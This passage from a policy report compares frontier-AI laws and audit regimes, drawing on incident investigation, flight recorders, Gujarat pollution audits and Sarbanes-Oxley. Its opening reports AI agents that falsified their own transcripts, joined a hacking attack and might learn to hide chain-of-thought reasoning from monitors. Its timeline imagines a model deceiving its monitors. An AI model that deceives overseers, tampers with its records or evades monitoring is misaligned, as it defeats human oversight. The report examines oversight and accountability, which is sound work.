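Developers could make the record worse by accident. If they penalise a model in training whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought for reasons like this. The agents in July went to great lengths to falsify their tool calls but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One of them suggested that the reasoning might not be logged. Later models may disguise theirs, especially if their training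 data includes published accounts of how investigators read the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI has already reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its chain of thought is a less dependable guide to misbehaviour.

### Flight recorders and accident investigators

A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the LessWrong forum called on OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It is independent of airlines, manufacturers and the aviation regulator, and can compel them to produce evidence. The manufacturer's engineers usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board chooses the questions and publishes its own conclusion about the cause. OpenAI set the dates its investigators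 could examine and could remove text from their report.

Flight recorders are a good model for some aspects of AI logs. Regulators specify in advance what the recorders must capture, and their cases are built to survive a crash. American law restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings, so investigators can listen to everything while the public mostly reads a transcript of the relevant parts. A similar rule could protect customers' data and developers' secrets without hiding them from investigators.

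The comparison with flight recorders fails in several ways. OpenAI's agents tampered with their own transcripts, which an aircraft does not do with its recorder. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks, whereas a crash is hard to miss. A chain of thought is not a measurement of anything, while a flight recorder mostly stores physical measurements such as altitude and airspeed.

The amount of material differs too, since a few specialists can study the data from one flight, but no team could have read the 1,300 transcripts in six days. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of the reading and found that these agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but did not make clear that it was malicious. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one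 of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Investigators of AI incidents could have one advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot fly a crashed aircraft again. A developer that keeps a model's weights can restart the model from the same situation thousands of times, changing one condition at a time. An investigator could then learn how often the agents attack when every task is possible, or when they cannot communicate. The three researchers at OpenAI could not run such tests on the main model.

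## What laws and bills require

OpenAI voluntarily invited outside investigators in after the attack on Hugging Face. A law can make such access mandatory, but only for the companies, events and documents it covers.

A workable legal duty to show that AI models are safe states who must comply, what triggers the duty, what the company has to show, who receives the evidence, who checks it and what the penalty is. A law that didn't specify which companies it covered or what counted as showing safety would be almost impossible for a court to enforce. Illinois has written a duty with these details for audits. Every year from January 2028, developers that have trained a very large model and have revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor to establish whether they followed the state's rules and their own safety framework. They must publish the result and send it to two state offices. A developer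 that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time.

### The main laws side by side

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also sets rules for general-purpose models. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would create federal oversight.

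| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Model duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Bill |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers with a model above 10^25 operations | Developers that spend heavily on AI research |
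| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Summary of training data | Safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice | Required |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Commission can test models; outside evaluators under the Code | Independent audits |
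| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

### Which developers and which risks

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach that total. Operations used in later fine-tuning also count, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

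A developer's obligations depend on its revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A start-up with an equally large model but revenue of $400 million must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. It does not need a safety framework or an audit. Some summaries give different thresholds for New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a test of 100 casualties, but neither figure appears in the amended text.

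Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower and has no revenue condition. The FRONTIER Act would tie coverage to investment in AI research and development, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced it. A spending test could cover a company that the state laws would miss because it built a dangerous model with unusually little computation. California addresses this problem more slowly, by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

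The state laws are also limited to catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user.

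If a model left missed payments out of loan summaries at a hundred banks and cost them $2 billion, the loss would still fall outside this definition, because leaving out a payment is none of those three things. The failures that most worry financial supervisors fall under the state laws only if they involve cyberattacks. Most military uses are also outside the laws' scope, because all three exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The developer still has to publish its framework, but the states cannot use these laws to examine how the Pentagon uses the model.

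### What developers publish and what they report in private

The state laws require a developer's safety framework to describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, the security of the model's weights and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The legislatures did not set these thresholds. The ten matters also include the use of outside evaluators, but a developer that rarely uses them could comply by saying so.

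Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls New York's and California's framework requirements identical, but the wording differs slightly. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each matter. A court might rely on those words to find a vague framework inadequate, though nobody has tested them yet.

A developer must comply with the framework it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't. It may change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require a state official to find the justification convincing, so a developer can openly lower a threshold and then comply with the lower one.

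When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can publish this information in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but it must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

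The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could make public documents more reliable than voluntary ones, but the laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrote "our measurements do not show a doubling" when its best estimate was just under double would have a good defence if the sentence was literally true, although a prosecutor could reply that a true sentence can mislead.

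State officials receive some information that the public does not. Roughly every three months, a large developer must send each state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Public records laws do not cover these summaries. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. That office can add reporting rules without another vote in the legislature.

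### Why few incidents count

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three require notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The three states define these incidents identically and narrowly, which limits the effect of the shorter deadline. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

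The rule on deception leaves some room to dispute Goyal and colleagues' view that California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and the agents' falsification of their own transcripts was arguably a different behaviour. But California would also have had to show that the falsification demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois would face the same difficulty over a similar breach in 2027.

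A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident, or learns the facts, would not have made OpenAI find the Medicare breach any sooner. None of the three laws sets a schedule for searching old logs.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outsider to check any of this. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

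The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would presumably count, but it is less clear whether running a joint business group with the developer would. Anthropic runs such a group with Accenture, the parent company of Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. The law also does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The law does not mention access to the weights or a minimum number of tests. The auditor's task is to determine whether the developer complied, and she could probably do that by reading records and interviewing staff, without running the model.

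The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those offices ask to see the report, the developer can still redact it, so the state that orders the audit is entitled to see less than the auditor. The act exempts any unredacted copy that officials obtain from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests the drafters expected that officials might get one in some other way, perhaps through a lawsuit.

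The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed criteria for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about how many tests a developer can skip and still be in substantial compliance. Illinois does not require the auditor to decide whether the developer's framework is good enough.

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). These bodies must show that they have expertise in assessing AI risks and are independent of the companies they assess. The law states that no developer has to engage one or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who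 wrote the bill, also describes the framework as voluntary.

A developer may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider that the developer underwent an audit to a standard identified under SB 813, although the audit does not settle the case.

A companion law requires California to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The public will be able to report misconduct. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the digest of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A ban that ends with the audit does little to stop auditors from being lenient in the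 hope of being hired afterwards.

### Europe's regulator can test the model itself

The EU relies less on auditors that developers choose. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including adversarially, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

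The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these broad duties into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They also commit to having qualified outside evaluators test each such model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could apply often while auditors are scarce.

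The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even though nobody was injured.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access to the model through the programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act does not require the Commission to announce each demand for documents, so a bank may not know that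 its supplier is under investigation.

Under this arrangement, the auditor does not depend on the developer for fees, but the Commission needs enough skilled staff to use its powers. It must also decide which models to examine, whereas the Illinois audit takes place every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### An invented developer in 2027 and 2028

Suppose Larkfield, a California company with revenue of $2 billion a year since 2025, supplies the model that summarises loan files. Its next model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the states' threshold and 30 times Europe's. On the 100,000 chips described above, training lasts about 87 days and passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations on the third day. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this threshold, so it may have to do so before training begins. Larkfield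 sells the model in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

| Date | Event | What Larkfield must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect | File a disclosure statement with each state, naming its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the administrative costs. Its Californian framework can serve New York too, if it is detailed enough |
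| About every three months | It assesses the risks of models its staff use | Send confidential summaries to California, New York and Illinois |
| 1 March 2027 | It releases the model | Publish a report with its risk assessments by that day, with machine-readable summaries for Illinois, and give the AI Office its model report |
| 7 June 2027, 9 a.m. | It learns that the model deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 10 June, and to California by 22 June |
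| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | Publish a framework that meets the Illinois rules and hire an auditor during the year |
| 3 April 2028 | It releases a modified model without repeating a weapons test its framework requires | Publish a new report on the model. It has also broken its own framework |
| 1 September 2028 | The auditor delivers her report | Publish a summary and a redacted copy by 1 October, and send the copy to the two Illinois offices |

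Larkfield can use much the same documents in all three states. Its most demanding new task is the audit, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public could wait until late 2028 or later for the first reports.

The auditor would find the skipped weapons test by comparing the framework with Larkfield's release records. Her report must describe a material deviation like this one and give Larkfield's reasons. Larkfield could redact the details of the test, since they might help someone build a weapon, but it would struggle to justify hiding that it skipped the test. Once the report was public, the attorneys general of California and New York could read it. Both states require developers to follow their own frameworks but don't require audits, so an audit under Illinois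 law could provide evidence for cases there.

If all three states imposed the maximum for a first violation, Larkfield would pay $3 million, or about 13 hours' revenue. The European maximum would be 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. Bad publicity might cost Larkfield more than the state penalties, especially if banks started asking what else it had skipped.

The bank that uses the summaries would learn from the report that Larkfield had neglected a test for weapons risk, but not how often the model leaves out a missed payment, because no state requires Larkfield to measure that. If the bank uses a smaller Larkfield model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the state laws may not require a report on it.

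### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, before introducing the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors circulated a draft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify auditors. Large developers would have to hire one to check that they were complying with their frameworks and that the frameworks were adequate. The Illinois audit covers only compliance. An auditor judging adequacy could fault a developer for following a weak framework, but would need a standard for what counts as adequate.

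The sponsors then revised the text. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said he had backed the first version so that they could develop a better bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the version introduced on 23 July would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size.

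The bill would also let the government issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, Larkfield's fines would reach Europe's $60 million maximum in six days. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, and that breaches of the bill's other rules could cost up to $1 million a day each.

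According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Larkfield's lawyers would want to know whether the Illinois audit requirement, enacted in 2026 but not in force until 2028, counts as new. Even if it survived, a federal audit might replace it. All three state laws let developers comply with certain federal rules instead of the matching state ones, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

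Two other proposals provide for testing the models themselves. The National Security Agency would run the tests under Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, and qualified third parties would run them under Anthropic's draft bill. Under either proposal, passing or failing the tests would not show whether Larkfield had followed its own framework.

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, but the committees have to start again.

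The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which should help it whichever party controls the committees. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The administration may therefore welcome the bill's limits on states but dislike its new federal duties, while supporters of the state laws may have the opposite reaction. A bill that depends on both groups could easily fail, so Larkfield would be unwise to delay preparing for the Illinois audit in the hope that Congress will cancel it.

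### Explaining a model's behaviour

The three state laws require developers to describe how they look for dangerous abilities and what they do when they find them, but not to explain why a model behaves as it does. Larkfield's auditor could report full compliance even if nobody at the company knew why its model left missed payments out of loan summaries. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also describe its requirements in terms of frameworks, audits and reports, and Anthropic's proposed tests would measure what a model does.

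The EU requires more information about how a developer made its model. The technical documentation must cover the model's design, its training methods and the reasons for the main choices, including what the developer was trying to optimise. An engineer could use this to narrow down the causes of a fault, but it would not show what happened inside the network when the model processed a particular loan file.

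The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations in its rules for high-risk uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The systems must also be transparent enough for those organisations to interpret their outputs. Under Article 86, a person affected by a significant decision based on such a system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

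The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. From 2 December 2027, a German bank that used Larkfield's model to help assess a loan applicant might have to tell her that the model summarised her file, that a loan officer made the decision, and that two missed payments counted against her. The bank could explain this without knowing anything about how the model works internally. If the model had invented one of the payments, the explanation would help her find the error, and the log would help the bank confirm it. Neither would show why the model invented the payment, and the act does not require Larkfield to find out.

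## What compulsory audits have achieved in other fields

Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028, so evidence on whether compulsory audits change a company's conduct has to come from other fields. The closest are hiring software in New York City and large online platforms in Europe, where auditors also examine algorithms. Researchers have measured the effects of audits much better in two less similar fields, factory pollution and company accounts.

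### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, and under city guidance employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

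For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Even the reports that existed were often hard to find, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that counts the software's score for 30% of the decision and the interview for 40% falls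 outside the law, even though the score could decide between two close candidates. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

Employers also have a motive to decide they are exempt. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant who wants to sue. An employer that wrongly publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year, but only if somebody catches it.

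The state comptroller's audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, published in December 2025, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. When state auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

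The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had made it rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells help with these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on decisions made by algorithms.

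Better enforcement would not settle what makes a good audit. The city's rules specify what the auditor must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can exclude data from certain periods, as long as it discloses this. None of these studies measured whether hiring in the city became less biased.

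### Online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must assess compliance with all the act's obligations to "a reasonable level of assurance". In accounting, this phrase means high but not absolute confidence. The paper predicts that the audit requirement will help create an algorithmic auditing industry.

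Large accounting firms did much of the early auditing. The references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) show that EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, Snapchat, Pinterest and Apple's App Store. KPMG audited TikTok.

The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out or explain why it will not. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one obligation therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty, and readers have to check the report's findings on each obligation to see the difference.

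Some of the duties are hard to audit. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to children or to elections, but the act does not say how much they must reduce those risks. *Doing Audits Right?* examines another problem, sampling. If one post in 10,000 is illegal, an auditor who reads 1,000 posts chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding none. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same platform because they chose different samples.

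*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-round reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and argues for more direct testing of algorithms. It considers, for example, the duty to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal profile. An auditor can confirm from the company's documents that this option exists, but can only find out whether it works by opening test accounts, turning the recommendations off and seeing whether the feed changes.

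The audits' effects are difficult to determine because they began for all the largest platforms at about the same time, leaving no comparable group without audits. The Commission was also running its own investigations. In August 2024, a month before KPMG's report came out, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a rewards programme that the Commission feared was addictive. Britain's Online Safety Act links audits to investigations by letting the regulator, Ofcom, call for a report from an outside expert when it is investigating a possible breach.

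### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court made yearly pollution audits compulsory for certain factories in 1996. The factories chose and paid their auditors. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements they reported.

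Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the reform, which ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each chosen plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

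Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked plants that were still under the old arrangement. The auditors had reported that 73% of these plants emitted boiler dust at between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A false reading just under the limit makes a plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously low.

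Across all the pollutants, the estimates by Duflo and colleagues imply these results:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to rechecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed arrangement | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements in the second year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reform than at the others. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

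The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties explain why honest reports changed the behaviour of those plants most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

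The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed, although reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses for accuracy began. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

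Illinois's rule that an AI auditor's fee cannot depend on the result would not have solved Gujarat's problem, because a factory that could choose a lenient auditor did not need to pay more for a good report. An industry-wide fund for AI audits would come closer to Gujarat's reform if a regulator also assigned the auditors and sent a second team to repeat some of the tests. For the model that summarises loan files, the second team could test the same version on new invented files and compare how many missed payments the summaries left out in each test.

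The method would need changes to work for AI, though. Rechecking 20% of audits at nine large developers would mean fewer than two rechecks a year, so a regulator would probably have to recheck a larger share. Two AI auditors may also choose different tests and honestly disagree, whereas pollution auditors use the same instruments at the same outlet. An auditor who needs months to understand a developer's systems should stay for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors of company accounts for the same reason.

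### Company accounts after Enron

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, now hires them. The lead audit partner must change every five years, and the audit firm cannot sell the same client many kinds of consulting. Chief executives must personally certify the accounts. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but it did not.

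The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others once every three years, and publishes its findings.

Inspection seems to improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weak internal controls and to warn that a client might not survive. The countries differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

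The costs fell heavily on small companies. In a 2009 SEC survey, companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls spent an average of about $2.3 million a year complying with the rules on those controls. In a 2010 study, the economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rules first applied. He found that the rules made reported earnings more cautious but raised audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. These costs are an argument for exempting small AI developers from audits, as Illinois does.

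Two decades of inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, have not made deficient audits rare. The PCAOB counts an audit as deficient if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts are correct. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) give deficiency rates, including for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

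| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates overstate the problem in audits generally. Results are worse for brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

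The Big Four's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell to 8% in 2025. The two next-largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, takes the fall as a sign of real progress but cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the inspections do not give a full picture of a firm's quality.

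CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the firms' audits improved as much as the results suggest. Earlier trends pointed to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17%, and EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget and staff. The post calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement. It suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The calculation also treats the inspected audits as a random sample, so inspectors could have produced part of the fall by choosing less risky audits. Inspections were supposed to show the public how reliable audits are, but the public cannot tell whether the auditors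 improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let some of a manufacturer's employees check aircraft on its behalf. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. US airlines had an excellent safety record under the system, and the employees knew the aircraft better than any outsider could.

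The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in aircraft certification. Its new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight tests in 2016. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. Some FAA test staff knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, did not. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

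Boeing paid the employees who checked its work for the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, according to a House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibiting managers from interfering with them.

More independent employees might still have missed the fault, because some of the people who needed to reassess MCAS never learned that it had become more powerful. AI systems change much more often than MCAS did, so their auditors need to be told about significant changes and have the authority to reopen an approval.

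### Conditions that made audits work

Five conditions largely explain why only some of these audits changed conduct, and frontier AI does not yet fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Accountants have detailed rules, while platform auditors had to interpret vague duties | No detailed criteria that most auditors accept |
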